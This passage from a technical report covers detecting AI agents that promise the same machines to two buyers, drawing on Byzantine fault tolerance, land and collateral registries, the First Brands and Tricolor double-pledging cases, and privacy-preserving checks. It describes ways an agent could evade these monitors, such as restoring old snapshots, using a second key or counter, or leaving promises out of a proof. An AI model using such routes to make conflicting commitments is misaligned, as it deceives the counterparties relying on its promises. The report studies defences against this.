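Gupta and colleagues also argue that the trusted counter creates a bottleneck because it processes messages one after another. Their alternative uses 3f + 1 machines, and only the leader calls the trusted hardware, once per request. In a test with 97 machines, it handled up to 185% more requests than the protocols they criticise. Bessani and colleagues respond that a machine can run several counters in parallel, and that the leader needs about 50% more bandwidth with 3f + 1 machines. Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) support the point about parallelism in *Not eXactly Byzantine*. Their hardware-based protocol reached 178,000 operations per second with 40 machines under data-centre conditions. But they compared it only with other hardware-based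 protocols, so the result doesn't show which approach is faster.

Rollback is the most important objection for promises. An SGX program can save its encrypted state to disk, but SGX does not guarantee that it will later load the newest copy. The owner of the rental agent could have the device sign promise 17 for B, restore an earlier copy, and have it sign a different promise 17 for C. Bessani and colleagues reply that this is a weakness of SGX, not of trusted components in general, and that careful design avoids it. In Hybster, one of the protocols they defend, the counter and key exist only in the device's memory. An unplanned restart destroys them, and the protocol treats the machine as crashed. For a planned restart, an administrator takes a snapshot beforehand and reinstalls it afterwards.

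That is a good answer for a bank that trusts its administrators, but a weaker one when the device belongs to the principal whose agent makes the promises, because the principal could restore an old snapshot. Leinweber and Hartenstein also assume that operators do not attack their own hardware. Gupta and colleagues note that counters designed to resist rollback exist but take tens of milliseconds per operation. That delay would seriously slow a busy database but would hardly affect an agent that signs a few contracts a minute.

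### Finding the culprit afterwards

PeerReview, which Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, does not try to prevent contradictory messages. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and signs the latest hash when it sends a message. Other machines collect these signed hashes and audit the log. Two signed hashes that do not fit on one chain prove equivocation. The auditors also rerun the machine's program on the logged inputs and compare the results with the messages it sent. (PeerReview calls the auditors witnesses, but they read and replay the log as well as checking its consistency.)

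This approach needs no trusted hardware, only at least one correct auditor for each machine. However, PeerReview might prove that L sent contradictory orders only after both the landlord and the garage had been paid. It also cannot prove that a machine that has stopped answering is faulty, so the auditors can only mark it as suspect.

Replaying would work badly for an AI agent because a language model can give different replies to the same input. But a monitor for promises doesn't need to replay anything, because the capacity rule does not depend on why the agent made the promises.

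### From one statement per slot to compatible promises

Suppose the rental agent has to sign every promise with a trusted counter, a device that numbers promises consecutively. The agent has given B promise 17 and now offers C promise 18. C can see from the number that earlier promises exist, and can refuse to deal until it has seen them all. The agent cannot leave out promise 17, because C would notice the gap, and it cannot substitute a harmless promise, because the counter signs only one statement with each number. This works even if B and C sign a minute apart, before the log has published either promise. However, C must know that the agent has no second counter with a separate list of promises.

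A complete log may still contain two incompatible promises, since each has its own sequence number. Chun and colleagues acknowledge this limit in A2M, which holds a machine to one answer "even if that response is undetectably faulty".

Bessani and colleagues describe a database leader that gets two contradictory statements signed with counter values 47 and 55. A receiver that insists on an unbroken sequence stops at 46 if the leader withholds statement 47. If it has 47, it gets no further than 54, either because 55 is missing or because it detects the contradiction. The counter lets the receiver notice a missing statement but doesn't prevent the leader from getting both signed. uBFT has the same limitation, because its broadcast allows only one message per number but a leader could still put conflicting proposals under different numbers. The machines therefore also have to check the leader's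 messages in order or rely on signed summaries of them.

In a database, the contradiction is easy to recognise because the two statements assign different requests to the same position. C still needs the capacity rule to recognise a conflict between promises.

Bessani and colleagues describe a stricter design that derives each identifier from the subject of the statement, such as the sender and the position in the order of requests. The device signs only one statement per identifier, so a receiver can accept a statement without seeing any others. For rentals, an identifier could be "machine 12, week of 8 March". The device could then sign a promise of machine 12 for that week to B or to C, but not to both.

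Such a scheme would need a trusted list of machines, since the agent could otherwise promise a nonexistent machine 101. It would also need fixed rental periods, because "week of 8 March" and "10 to 12 March" are different identifiers for overlapping times. To enforce a promise to rent only to B, the device would have to reserve all 100 machines for every week the promise covered. If B cancelled, the slot would stay occupied unless the rules allowed a release.

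*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that propose database changes, such as purchase orders. A trusted component records what the agent read and what it proposes, hashes the whole record and gives it an identifier. The component never assigns that identifier to another hash, even if the attempt fails. An agent therefore cannot get one order approved and then substitute a different one under the same identifier. The prototype prevented every anomaly that He and Yu introduced in a suite of 28 test histories. It added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit.

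Permanent identifiers would not stop the agent from sealing one promise to B and another to C under separate identifiers. He and Yu's system therefore also checks a proposal against all the relevant data together. Their example is a 60-unit order when existing exposure is 20 and the cap is 100. They say the order is still valid if exposure rises to 45, but 60 + 45 is more than 100. The example works if exposure rises to 40 instead. The order then passes if only the exposure has changed (60 + 40 = 100) or only the cap has fallen to 80 (60 + 20 = 80), but it fails if both have changed, because 100 is more than 80. The capacity rule for the rental contracts is a joint check of the same kind.

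## How land and collateral registries stop one asset being promised twice

Courts dealt with double promises long before databases existed. Suppose a company sells its warehouse to B on Monday and again to C on Tuesday. Both buyers pay in full, neither knows about the other, and the company goes bankrupt. Each buyer can sue, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little, so the main question is who gets the warehouse. The same problem arises when a borrower pledges one machine to two lenders and repays neither.

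### Who gets the warehouse

Under the oldest rule, the earliest claim wins. By Tuesday the seller no longer owned the warehouse, so it had nothing to sell to C. This is logical but hard on C, which had no way to find out about a private sale. The rule also gives B no reason to tell anyone about its purchase.

American states therefore keep public records of deeds, and an unrecorded deed can lose to a later one under rules that vary by state. Under a notice rule, as in Texas, C wins if it paid without knowing about the sale to B. A recorded deed counts as notice to everyone, including buyers who never looked, so B could have protected itself by recording on Monday. Under a race rule, as in North Carolina, whoever records first wins, even if it knew about the other sale. Under a race-notice rule, as in California, C wins only if it bought without knowing about the sale to B and recorded first.

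Title registration, which Australia and England use, goes further. Ownership passes only when the registrar changes the entry for that piece of land. Until then, a signed deed gives B only a claim against the seller. If C registers first, C becomes the owner. In the Australian system, C usually keeps the land even if it had heard about B's purchase, unless it was involved in fraud.

| Rule | C registers on Wednesday, B never does | The same, but C knew about B when it bought | B registers on Wednesday, C on Thursday, and C bought without knowing about B |
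|---|---|---|---|
| **First in time** | B | B | B |
| **Notice** | C | B | C |
| **Race** | C | C | B |
| **Race-notice** | C | B | B |
| **Title registration** | C | Usually C | B |

For a commitment log, the race rule is the easiest to automate, because a program only has to compare the positions of two entries. A notice rule requires someone to work out what C knew on Tuesday. But the race rule lets C learn of B's deal, sign anyway and win by logging its own deal first.

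An American deed registry works much like a log with monitors. The clerk files deeds without deciding whether they are valid, and the buyer pays someone to search the records for earlier sales. A title register is closer to Bitcoin's list of unspent outputs. It holds one current entry per parcel, and a sale takes effect only when that entry changes.

B and C could both search a land registry on Monday morning, find nothing and pay, just as they could with a log. England deals with this through a priority search. A buyer about to complete a purchase asks for an official search of the register, and for the next 30 working days any rival application ranks behind that buyer's. A marketplace for machines could copy this by letting C reserve 60 machines for a minute while it reads the log. The marketplace would have to limit these reservations, or a competitor could block the agent's business by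 reserving everything.

### What an Article 9 filing contains

A company may issue thousands of invoices a day, so registering each one like a plot of land would be impractical. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all US states have enacted, uses a much simpler system for loans secured on property other than land and for most sales of unpaid invoices.

A lender files a short form, called a financing statement, usually in the state where the borrower is registered. The form has the borrower's name, the lender's name and an indication of the collateral, which can be as broad as "all assets". The loan agreement stays private. The filing normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it.

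Between two lenders that rely on filing, the first to file generally has priority. Suppose B lends $80,000 against a $100,000 invoice on Monday but files on Thursday, while C lends $80,000 against the same invoice on Tuesday and files on Wednesday. When the customer pays the invoice, C takes $80,000 and B gets the remaining $20,000, even if C knew about B's loan. Lenders can avoid this by filing before they lend, which Article 9 allows if the borrower agrees. They can then search the index and lend only after confirming that they are first. Logging a promise before closing the deal follows the same order.

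The filing does not identify the invoice, though. If C searches under the borrower's name, it might find "Lender B, all accounts receivable". C would learn that B may have a claim, but would have to ask whether B has lent against this particular invoice, how much B is owed and whether the borrower has already repaid B. The filing order also has exceptions. For example, a buyer of car-loan contracts can sometimes take priority over an earlier filer by taking possession of the contracts.

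Bruce Markell, a former bankruptcy judge, thinks lenders neglected these tools before the two large collapses of September 2025. In Bloomberg Law's *Auto Bankruptcies Show 'Astounding' Lapses in Loan Paper Trail* (2025), he points out that anyone can look up who has a financing stake in a company. A search is cheap, but a company with many lenders will have many filings, so finding another one is hardly a warning sign. The searcher would still need to know which assets each lender had been promised.

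### First Brands

First Brands, an American supplier of car parts, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. It had $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and more than $9 billion in liabilities, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Gelb lists $6.1 billion of debt on the balance sheet, $2.3 billion borrowed through special-purpose companies, about $2.3 billion in factoring and about $800 million in supply-chain finance (*First Brands*, 2026). The law firm Nelson Mullins warns against adding these figures together because the company's documents did not describe the categories consistently (*First Brands After Conversion*, 2026).

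Factoring means selling unpaid invoices at a discount to get the cash early. Prosecutors allege that First Brands employees, directed by founder Patrick James and his brother Edward, sold invoices that were fake, inflated or already pledged to someone else. A registry that checked for duplicates could have caught any invoice that First Brands pledged twice, but it would not have caught a fake invoice that First Brands sold only once. The alleged fakes were a large part of the scheme. The U.S. Attorney's Office puts the invoices that did not exist at billions of dollars and gives no separate figure for double pledging.

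The lenders had little chance of spotting either kind from the data they received. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud* describes the interim findings of Martin De Luca, a bankruptcy court examiner, who reported "widespread fraud" against the buyers of invoices. In North America, First Brands staff prepared spreadsheets by hand and uploaded them to PrimeRevenue, a platform for this kind of finance. Lenders typically did not see the invoices or compare the spreadsheets with First Brands' database. PrimeRevenue replied that it supplies the technology and does not verify invoices, and that De Luca never contacted it.

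First Brands executives told De Luca that European lenders were stricter and often drew data directly from a company's accounting system. They said European teams at Citi and BBVA were among those that turned First Brands down after finding problems with its information. These accounts come from people at the company under investigation, so they call for some caution, but they fit the rest of the findings. The North American lenders shared a platform whose data only the seller had checked.

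The way payments were routed also helped hide the problem. First Brands collected the money from its customers and was supposed to pass it on to the lenders. If customers had paid the lenders directly, two lenders with the same invoice would have expected the same payment, and one would soon have asked where its money was. De Luca found that First Brands could instead repay one lender, Leucadia, with money from new factoring. Two investors are suing Leucadia. They say it had claimed to control customer payments, and that such control would have exposed double pledging immediately. Jefferies, which owns Leucadia, denies fraud.

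Prosecutors also allege that companies owned by Patrick James borrowed from at least three lenders against inventory that First Brands had already pledged to its senior lenders. Searching the Article 9 index under the names of James's companies would not have turned up claims that lenders had filed against First Brands. To find those claims, the new lenders would have had to trace the inventory back to its seller and search under that name too.

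Two former First Brands executives have pleaded guilty. Peter Andrew Brumbergs told a judge in January 2026 that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral, as Bloomberg Law reported in *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). The former finance chief, Stephen Graham, pleaded guilty in March to four counts that included bank fraud and wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026). At least some double pledging is therefore admitted, but the James brothers have both pleaded not guilty, and Nelson Mullins still described the charges against them as allegations in September 2026. Patrick James has also said that De Luca's report identifies no document showing that he did anything wrong.

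De Luca may never finish the investigation, which used up its $7 million budget before the judge refused to allow more. On 1 September 2026 the judge moved the remaining cases into Chapter 7, the form of bankruptcy in which a trustee sells what is left. Nelson Mullins notes that the interim report did not settle who owned the disputed assets or whose claim came first. A clear priority rule is little use if nobody can afford to work out which assets existed and who bought them.

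### Tricolor

Tricolor sold used cars and made loans to the buyers, most of whom had little or no credit history. Cleary Gottlieb's *Tricolor* (2026) explains that the company funded this lending by borrowing from banks against pools of the car loans. It later moved the loans into new pools that backed bonds, and used the money from the bonds to repay the banks. Each car loan was supposed to leave one pool before it entered the next. If it stayed in both, Tricolor had pledged it twice. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025, it had about $1.9 billion in secured debt and roughly twenty lenders.

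By August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the indictment summarised in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). Prosecutors attribute the $800 million gap to double pledging and to altered data that made nearly worthless loans look healthy. In a civil case from August, *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), the SEC alleges that Tricolor told bond investors the loans were free of other claims when executives knew that many had been, or soon would be, pledged twice. Investors were still owed more than $945 million of principal at the time of the bankruptcy.

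The capacity rule would detect a conflict in these totals, since 2.2 is more than 1.4, but a monitor would have needed both figures to apply it. Each lender knew what Tricolor had pledged to it but not the total pledged to all lenders, and the figure for real collateral depended on records that Tricolor controlled.

Cars have a unique identifier, the vehicle identification number. Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Records Show Same Cars Tied to Thousands of Loans* (2025) reports that an early review found at least 29,000 of some 70,000 active loans, about 40%, were tied to vehicles that already secured other debts. The figures come from unnamed people involved in the investigation, and a repeated number isn't always fraud, because a dealer may repossess a car and sell it again with a new loan. Still, the lenders had no shared list of vehicle numbers to search, and comparing the numbers across all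 of them would have turned up thousands of cases to ask about.

Tricolor's own records were no substitute for a registry. *Money For Nothing* (2026), a summary of the indictment by the law firm Cadwalader, describes allegations that when auditors came to check, staff changed the entries showing which lender had a claim on each loan and added fake customer payments. In a secretly recorded call, the founder Daniel Chu allegedly worried that an auditor might ask staff to "pull this up on your screen".

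An append-only log would have exposed the changed entries if Tricolor had logged each pledge when making it. The fake payments would have been harder to catch, because a new false entry passes a consistency check as easily as a true one.

Three former Tricolor executives have pleaded guilty to fraud, according to Transport Topics' *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*. The finance chief Jerome Kollar and the finance executive Ameryn Seibold entered their pleas in December 2025, and the chief operating officer David Goodgame entered his in June 2026. Chu, the former chief executive, is contesting the case, and his lawyer told KEYT that many of the SEC's allegations are inaccurate. In late September, before a trial set for 19 October, Chu asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications, according to Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants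 In Fraud Case*.

### What makes a registry work

Land registries succeed because several conditions hold at once. Each parcel has its own number or description. Buyers have a strong reason to register because they can lose the land if they don't. Buyers and their mortgage lenders search the registry before they pay, and the law sets in advance which of two conflicting claims has priority.

Lenders to First Brands and Tricolor had a priority rule and at least some incentive to file, since a lender that doesn't file risks losing to one that does. But a priority rule by itself only decides who bears the loss. As the law professor Laura Coordes told Bloomberg Law, "Article 9 isn't going to come in and slap your wrist". The lenders lacked a search that could show whether anyone else had already financed a particular invoice or car loan.

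Nelson Mullins recommends using asset identifiers that work across all of a borrower's lenders and confirming invoices with the customers who supposedly owe the money. The confirmation matters because a registry can assign an identifier to a fake invoice. Land has less of this problem because a surveyor can inspect it. Gelb suggests that lenders also require the borrower to notify them of duplicate invoices, but concedes that some of these safeguards depend on the borrower being forthcoming. A shared search would not depend on the borrower in this way. Because lenders may not want to show their invoices to competitors, some registries compare hashes of invoices instead.

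### Machines, exclusivity and effort

Machines can meet all these conditions if the marketplace treats each slot, such as "machine 12, week of 8 March", like a parcel of land and the data centre acts as the registrar. Even if the agent has signed, B has no right to a machine until the data centre enters the booking. The data centre will not enter a second booking for the same machine and week. This works better than most registries because the data centre also controls who can log in to the machines.

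If the contracts promise only "60 machines", the registry is closer to Article 9, although the quantity makes an entry more informative than a filing against "all assets". The registry then needs both an outside capacity figure and a rule for dividing the 100 machines. If the earlier entry has priority, B gets 60 and C gets 40 plus a claim for the missing 20. If the buyers share the shortage in proportion to their contracts, each gets 50. Proportional sharing gives C more machines, but it removes much of B's reason to log early, because B no longer gets more by being first.

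A promise to rent only to B has no serial number, but a vague entry like an Article 9 filing does less harm here because the promise covers a whole class of deals. An entry with the agent's name, "all machine rentals" and the dates is enough to warn C. Naming only the agent leaves a gap, though, because its principal could rent to C through another agent, much as a lender searching for James's companies would have missed the claims against First Brands. Entries about exclusivity therefore have to cover the principal and any related companies.

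It is less clear what B should receive if the agent rents to C anyway. The agent promised B not to make such a deal, so a court cannot simply hand B the disputed asset. English land registration offers a useful device, which is a restriction that a lender can enter on the register to stop the registrar from registering a sale without the lender's consent. The data centre could similarly refuse bookings from anyone but B while the exclusive contract lasts.

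Promises of effort are the least suited to a registry. Suppose the agent promises B its best efforts to find a buyer for B's old equipment, and promises C the same. A registry would have no item to number and no obvious total to compare the promises with. The promises may not even conflict, because the agent can run several copies of itself, so working for C may take nothing away from B. If each contract instead specified something measurable, such as 1,000 hours of computing time, a monitor could detect that the agent had promised 2,000 hours but could pay for only 1,200. The monitor still could not tell whether the agent had spent those hours trying to sell B's equipment.

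## Finding conflicts without revealing the promises

When C can look up the agent's other promises in a log, C also learns that B is renting 60 machines in the second week of March. If B and C are competitors, C may guess that B is about to launch something. The agent also has a reason to keep its bookings private, because a buyer who sees that nobody has booked the machines yet will offer less for them.

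Invoices reveal just as much. *Invoice Financing of Supply Chains with Blockchain technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the example of Fran, a farmer who sells eggs to a regional store and wants to buy more from another farmer, Tom, to fill a larger order. She doesn't want Tom to learn what the store pays her, and she doesn't want a third farmer, Eric, to learn who her customer is or that she is short of cash. Privacy law also restricts what lenders can tell each other about customers, according to ICC DSI's *Key Trade Documents and Data Elements on the Frontlines*, and a lender that names a borrower to its competitors may lose that borrower's business.

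### Fingerprints of invoices

The simplest way to compare secret documents is to compare their hashes. The company MonetaGo runs a registry that does this for invoices and other trade documents. Swift's *Trade Finance Validation Service* explains that a lender submits selected details of a document, which MonetaGo hashes into a "digital fingerprint" and checks against those already registered. If two lenders have registered the same invoice, both get an alert, but neither sees the other's documents. MonetaGo itself learns more, because banks have to hand over their customers' commercially sensitive data, as its technology chief says in a case study by the chipmaker AMD.

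The registry started in India, where small firms sell their invoices to lenders on online platforms under a scheme called TReDS. Trade Treasury Payments' *MonetaGo and TReDS's role in India's factoring industry* reports that the platforms discovered duplicate financing in 2017 and asked MonetaGo for a blockchain-based check, which went live in March 2018. MonetaGo switched to a different blockchain in 2021 and stopped using blockchains in May 2024 because they were too slow, too expensive and hard to scale. It now uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it. The banks therefore rely on the hardware and on MonetaGo instead of a ledger they all hold.

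Singapore's banks joined in June 2023. GTR's *Singapore goes live with anti-fraud registry to eliminate duplicate financing* traces their registry to collapses in 2020, including that of the oil trader Hin Leong, which was accused of financing the same trade at several banks. The service is also available over Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. More than 11,000 institutions can now connect, according to FF News, but that figure doesn't show how many do. Standard Chartered's *We’ve completed the industry-first pilot of Trade Financing Validation Service* (2022) describes a trial with mock data that returned exact and "suspiciously similar" matches.

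It is hard to tell how many duplicates the registry catches. The Reserve Bank of India's *Entity-wise TReDS Statistics* (2026) show that users uploaded 179,874 invoices to the Indian platforms in July 2026 and lenders financed 170,263 of them, worth about 363 billion rupees, but the statistics do not report duplicates. The central bank's June 2026 rules for the platforms don't mention fingerprints. They require the seller to declare that nobody else has financed the invoice, and the platform to file each sale with a central registry (Reserve Bank of India, 2026).

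In GTR's *Singapore’s anti-fraud trade registry eyes expansion*, an executive at DBS, one of the banks that led the project, called the registry a "huge success" and said it had flagged "a number of cases" of possible fraud. But other sources in the article said that banks submit relatively few transactions and that some large lenders don't use the registry routinely. The registry also doesn't yet cover deals made outside Singapore, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Trade Finance Registry* page.

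A similar registry in the United Arab Emirates, Haifin, checked invoices worth 120 billion dirhams ($32.7 billion) in 2023. Its chief executive reported "a very high incidence of duplicate finance requests" in GTR's *UAE Trade Connect rebrands as Haifin, eyes international expansion*, but gave no number. Two of its founding banks have since left, according to Unlock Blockchain.

### Altered and guessed invoices

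Exact matching is easy to defeat. If a borrower shows invoice INV-1042 to one lender and INV-1042A to another, the two hashes will look unrelated. An honest typing error has the same effect.

A registry can look for partial matches by hashing several combinations of fields. A hash of the seller, customer, date and amount, for example, may match even if the invoice number doesn't. A borrower who changes the amount by one cent might still escape detection, and looser combinations also match legitimate invoices, such as those for two identical deliveries on the same day. A match therefore needs a closer look, and Haifin leaves it to the banks to decide whether it is an attempted fraud.

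The opposite problem is that outsiders can guess what is in an invoice. If the fingerprint is a plain hash, they may be able to hash one guess after another until they find a match. Standard Chartered says that nobody can reverse-engineer the fingerprints to reveal the data behind them, but this kind of guessing doesn't require running the hash formula backwards, which is infeasible with a good formula. A rival who has the fingerprints and already knows the seller and the customer can try 10,000 invoice numbers, 30 dates and every whole-dollar amount up to $100,000, which makes 30 billion combinations. A good graphics card can hash them all in under a minute, and the combination that matches reveals the price. Plain hashes might be acceptable in a closed registry, but they would protect very little in a public log.

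Adding a random number to each invoice before hashing it would prevent guessing but also matching, because two lenders would add different numbers to the same invoice. A keyed hash instead mixes the same secret key into every hash, so repeated invoices still match, but a rival without the key cannot test its guesses.

Anyone who has the key can still test guesses, so it matters who holds it. If the registry keeps the key, it can apply the key to invoices without being able to read them. The lender disguises the invoice with a random number, the registry applies the key, and the lender removes the disguise. A lender would have to send the registry a separate request for each guess, and the registry would notice if it received 30 billion of them.

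Private set intersection lets two lenders find the invoices they have in common without a registry. In one common version, each lender converts every invoice into a number h. The first lender raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the second uses a secret power b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out either power. They then swap lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own power. An invoice that both hold ends up as the same number on both lists, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The lenders learn which invoices they share and how long each other's list is, but they can't read each other's remaining invoices.

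This works well for two lenders, but 40 banks would need 780 pairwise comparisons and would have to repeat them as new invoices came in. A lender could also add guessed invoices to its own list, unless the protocol required something the lender could not make up, such as the customer's signature on each invoice.

Fingerprints and set intersection can only detect when the same item appears in two places. They could have matched Tricolor's vehicle numbers, but they can't add up the quantities in the rental contracts.

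### One tag for each asset

A public log needs a fingerprint that nobody can guess and that still repeats when the agent promises the same thing twice. For the slot "machine 12, week of 8 March", the agent can compute one by hashing the slot's name with its own secret key. It logs the fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the agent used its registered key and a slot on the data centre's list, without revealing the key or the slot. If the agent promises machine 12 for that week to B and then to C, the same fingerprint appears twice. Readers learn that the agent has promised some slot twice, but not which machine or week, or to whom. C knows which slot it was promised, so it also learns that someone else has a claim to that slot.

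These tags are called nullifiers in digital currencies such as Zcash. A payment reveals the coin's nullifier but not the coin, and the network rejects any payment that repeats an earlier nullifier.

The idea goes back to the electronic cash that David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed in 1988. They wanted shops to accept digital coins without contacting the bank, so a shop couldn't know whether the customer had already spent a coin elsewhere. They also wanted to prevent the bank from tracing honest customers. To spend a coin, the customer answers a random challenge from the shop. One answer reveals nothing about who the customer is, but answers to two different challenges for the same coin reveal the customer's account number.

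The original scheme split the account number into many pairs of pieces. Later versions use a straight line, which is easier to follow. Suppose the account number is k = 5 and the coin has a secret slope of 3. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The coin's line is then

y = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

The first shop picks x = 2, and the customer answers y = 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. The bank later receives the point (2, 11), which doesn't help it find k. The line could have k = 5 and slope 3, but it could also have k = 1 and slope 5, since 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. Each of the 17 possible account numbers fits this point with exactly one slope.

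If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop picks x = 7. The answer is 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves 9. The bank now has two points, (2, 11) and (7, 9), and can solve for the line:

- From the first point to the second, x rises by 5 and y changes by 9 − 11 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. So 5 × slope = 15, and the slope is 3.
- Then k = 11 − 3 × 2 = 5.

The bank has identified the customer. A real system replaces 17 with a number around 256 bits long, so that nobody can guess k and two shops almost never pick the same x. The customer must also fix the line when withdrawing the coin and prove that each answer lies on it. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could give the second shop any number.

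A commitment log could use the same method to keep honest agents anonymous. Each slot would have its own line, k would be the agent's registration number, and x would be the hash of the promise. An agent that logs the same promise twice produces the same point and reveals nothing, but if it logs a different promise for the same slot, anyone reading the log can use the two points to identify it. Using the agent's signing key as k would be a mistake, because a conflict would then let any reader forge the agent's signature.

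An agent with two registered keys could still get two different tags for one slot. The data centre could prevent this by attaching a secret to each slot and requiring agents to compute the tag from that secret, but the data centre could then recognise every tag and see which slots the agent had promised. If B releases the agent from its promise, the slot needs a new tag before the agent can promise it to C.

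Tags can even detect the conflict in the original contracts, if the agent has to publish one for every machine. The agent can't choose 60 machines for B and 60 for C out of 100 without using at least 20 of them twice. But every reader would see 60 tags appear at once and learn how many machines B had rented.

### Adding up hidden quantities

The agent can hide the quantities by sealing them. A sealed value fixes a number so that the agent can reveal it later but cannot change it. (Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it is not a promise to do anything.) A common kind is the Pedersen commitment, which hides a quantity v as

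vG + rH

where r is a random number and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Unlike a plain hash, this can't be undone by trying every quantity from 1 to 100, because some r makes each of them fit.

Anyone can add sealed values without opening them. If the agent seals 60 for B with r₁ and 60 for C with r₂, the sum is 120G + (r₁ + r₂)H, a sealed 120. C can subtract this from the public capacity, 100G, to get a sealed −20. The agent must then provide a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number lies between 0 and, say, 2³² − 1. It cannot here, because the arithmetic wraps around, turning −20 into a number of about 250 bits. If C wanted only 40 machines, the hidden number would be 0 and the proof would succeed.

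Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built and timed a system that uses this calculation. In the test case, one AI agent proves to another that a customer's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. A 32-bit proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check on one ordinary cloud processor. Each proof works only for the request it answers. The rental agent's proof would similarly need to be tied to a recent tree head. Otherwise, the agent could show C a proof it had made before promising anything to B.

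C must also know what went into the total:

| Quantities in the total | Capacity left | Can the agent prove it is not negative? |
|---|---|---|
| B 60, C 40 | 0 | Yes |
| B 60, C 60 | −20 | No |
| B 60, C 60, accomplice −20 | 0 | Yes, unless each quantity needs its own range proof |
| C 60, with B left out | 40 | Yes |

Range proofs on the individual quantities deal with the accomplice. They take little space to store. Gopalakrishna combined 16 range proofs into a single 928-byte proof, although generating it took about 173 milliseconds.

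Leaving out B is harder to prevent, because 60 really is less than 100 and the proof is therefore valid. Gopalakrishna stresses that such a proof covers the sealed value and "never the system of record", and considers this a bigger limitation than the work needed to produce the proof. The proposed remedy is protected hardware that certifies which program read the value, which Gopalakrishna has tested only with a mock authority. Even with real hardware, an agent that kept its contract with B in a second order book could still pass.

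C can do better by taking every entry under the agent's key and adding up the sealed values itself. To hide B's promise, the agent would then have to keep it off the log or use another key. This works only if the log shows which entries belong to the agent, so the agent can't be anonymous.

### Asking the other lenders

Another solution is to get the quantities from the people who are owed them. *Octopus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a system to counter loan stacking, in which a borrower takes out loans from many lenders without intending to repay them. The existing lenders supply the sealed amounts so that a new lender can check whether the borrower's total debt is below a limit. Because the amounts come from the lenders, the borrower can't leave out a loan from any lender in the system.

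To avoid naming the borrower, the new lender sends each existing lender a list of encrypted numbers, one for each customer in a large group. The number is 1 for the borrower and 0 for everyone else. The existing lender multiplies each number by its record for that customer and adds up the results without decrypting them. Every other customer's record is multiplied by 0, so the sum contains only the borrower's record. This is a simple form of private information retrieval, and Octopus uses a faster version. The new lender adds up the sealed amounts it gets back and checks that they match a sealed total from the borrower. The new lender and the borrower then work out together whether the total is below the limit, without the borrower seeing the limit or the lender seeing the total.

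In a test on 800 servers in different places, a query took about half a second on average, which would be fast enough for renting machines. B would report its own claim to 60 machines, and C would learn only that the agent could not supply another 60. But Octopus assumes that the existing lenders report truthfully. A buyer colluding with the agent could report 10 machines instead of 60.

B and C can still prove the conflict later, even though the log hides the quantities, if the agent gave each buyer the random number used to seal that buyer's quantity. They can show a court both quantities and both random numbers, and the court can check them against the log.

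### What timing, counterparties and volume reveal

An observer can learn a lot from a log without opening any sealed values. If B's managers visit the data centre on Tuesday morning and a new entry appears at noon, an observer can easily guess that it is B's. If B uses the same public key in every contract, readers can count its deals and see which agents it works with. The number of entries shows how busy an agent is, and a fund may refuse to use a log that reveals how many positions it has.

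The answers to queries leak information too. Suppose C asks whether 50 machines are available, then asks about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After at most seven answers, C can work out that exactly 40 are free, so others have booked 60. To limit this, the agent could treat each request as a binding offer or limit the number of requests. Octopus serves the same purpose by requiring the borrower to authorise each query.

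Most of these leaks have remedies, but the remedies have drawbacks. B can use a new key for each contract, but this makes it harder to build a reputation. The operator can publish entries in hourly batches, which hides their timing but gives the agent up to an hour to sign a second contract before anyone sees the first. Agents can add dummy entries, which everyone then has to download and check. In Li and colleagues' system, a relay adds noise to the lenders' responses to help hide who else has borrowed from them. *Private, Auditable, and Distributed Ledger for Financial Institutes* (Eloul, Satsangi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ledger from JP Morgan that hides who trades with whom but still lets an auditor check a bank's liquidity or credit risk.

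### When someone has to read the contract

The proofs above are fast because they check a rule fixed in advance, such as whether a sum is at most 100. If the agent's contract with B commits it to "give priority to B's reasonable needs", there is no number to seal, and someone has to read the text to decide whether it conflicts with the contract with C.

A language model could read the contracts, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model had produced the verdict without revealing the contracts. This takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover the model's whole calculation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts the time at about 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the same paper, proving only a character-by-character comparison of two texts takes less than a second, but C could not use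 that comparison to tell whether two differently worded promises conflict. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) cites one system that needs minutes per query and another that is "thousands of times slower than plain inference". It also points out that such a proof shows only that the model ran correctly, and the model's answer may still be wrong.

B and C could wait a few minutes for a proof before signing a week's rental, but they would still have to trust the model's judgement. They could instead run the model on both contracts inside confidential-computing hardware, which is much faster than proving the calculation, but they would then have to trust the hardware as well.

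## Checking promises that depend on conditions

The capacity rule adds up all the promises in force, as though the agent will have to deliver on every one. That is too strict for promises that take effect only under certain conditions. Suppose the agent has 100 machines and makes two promises for the week of 8 March:

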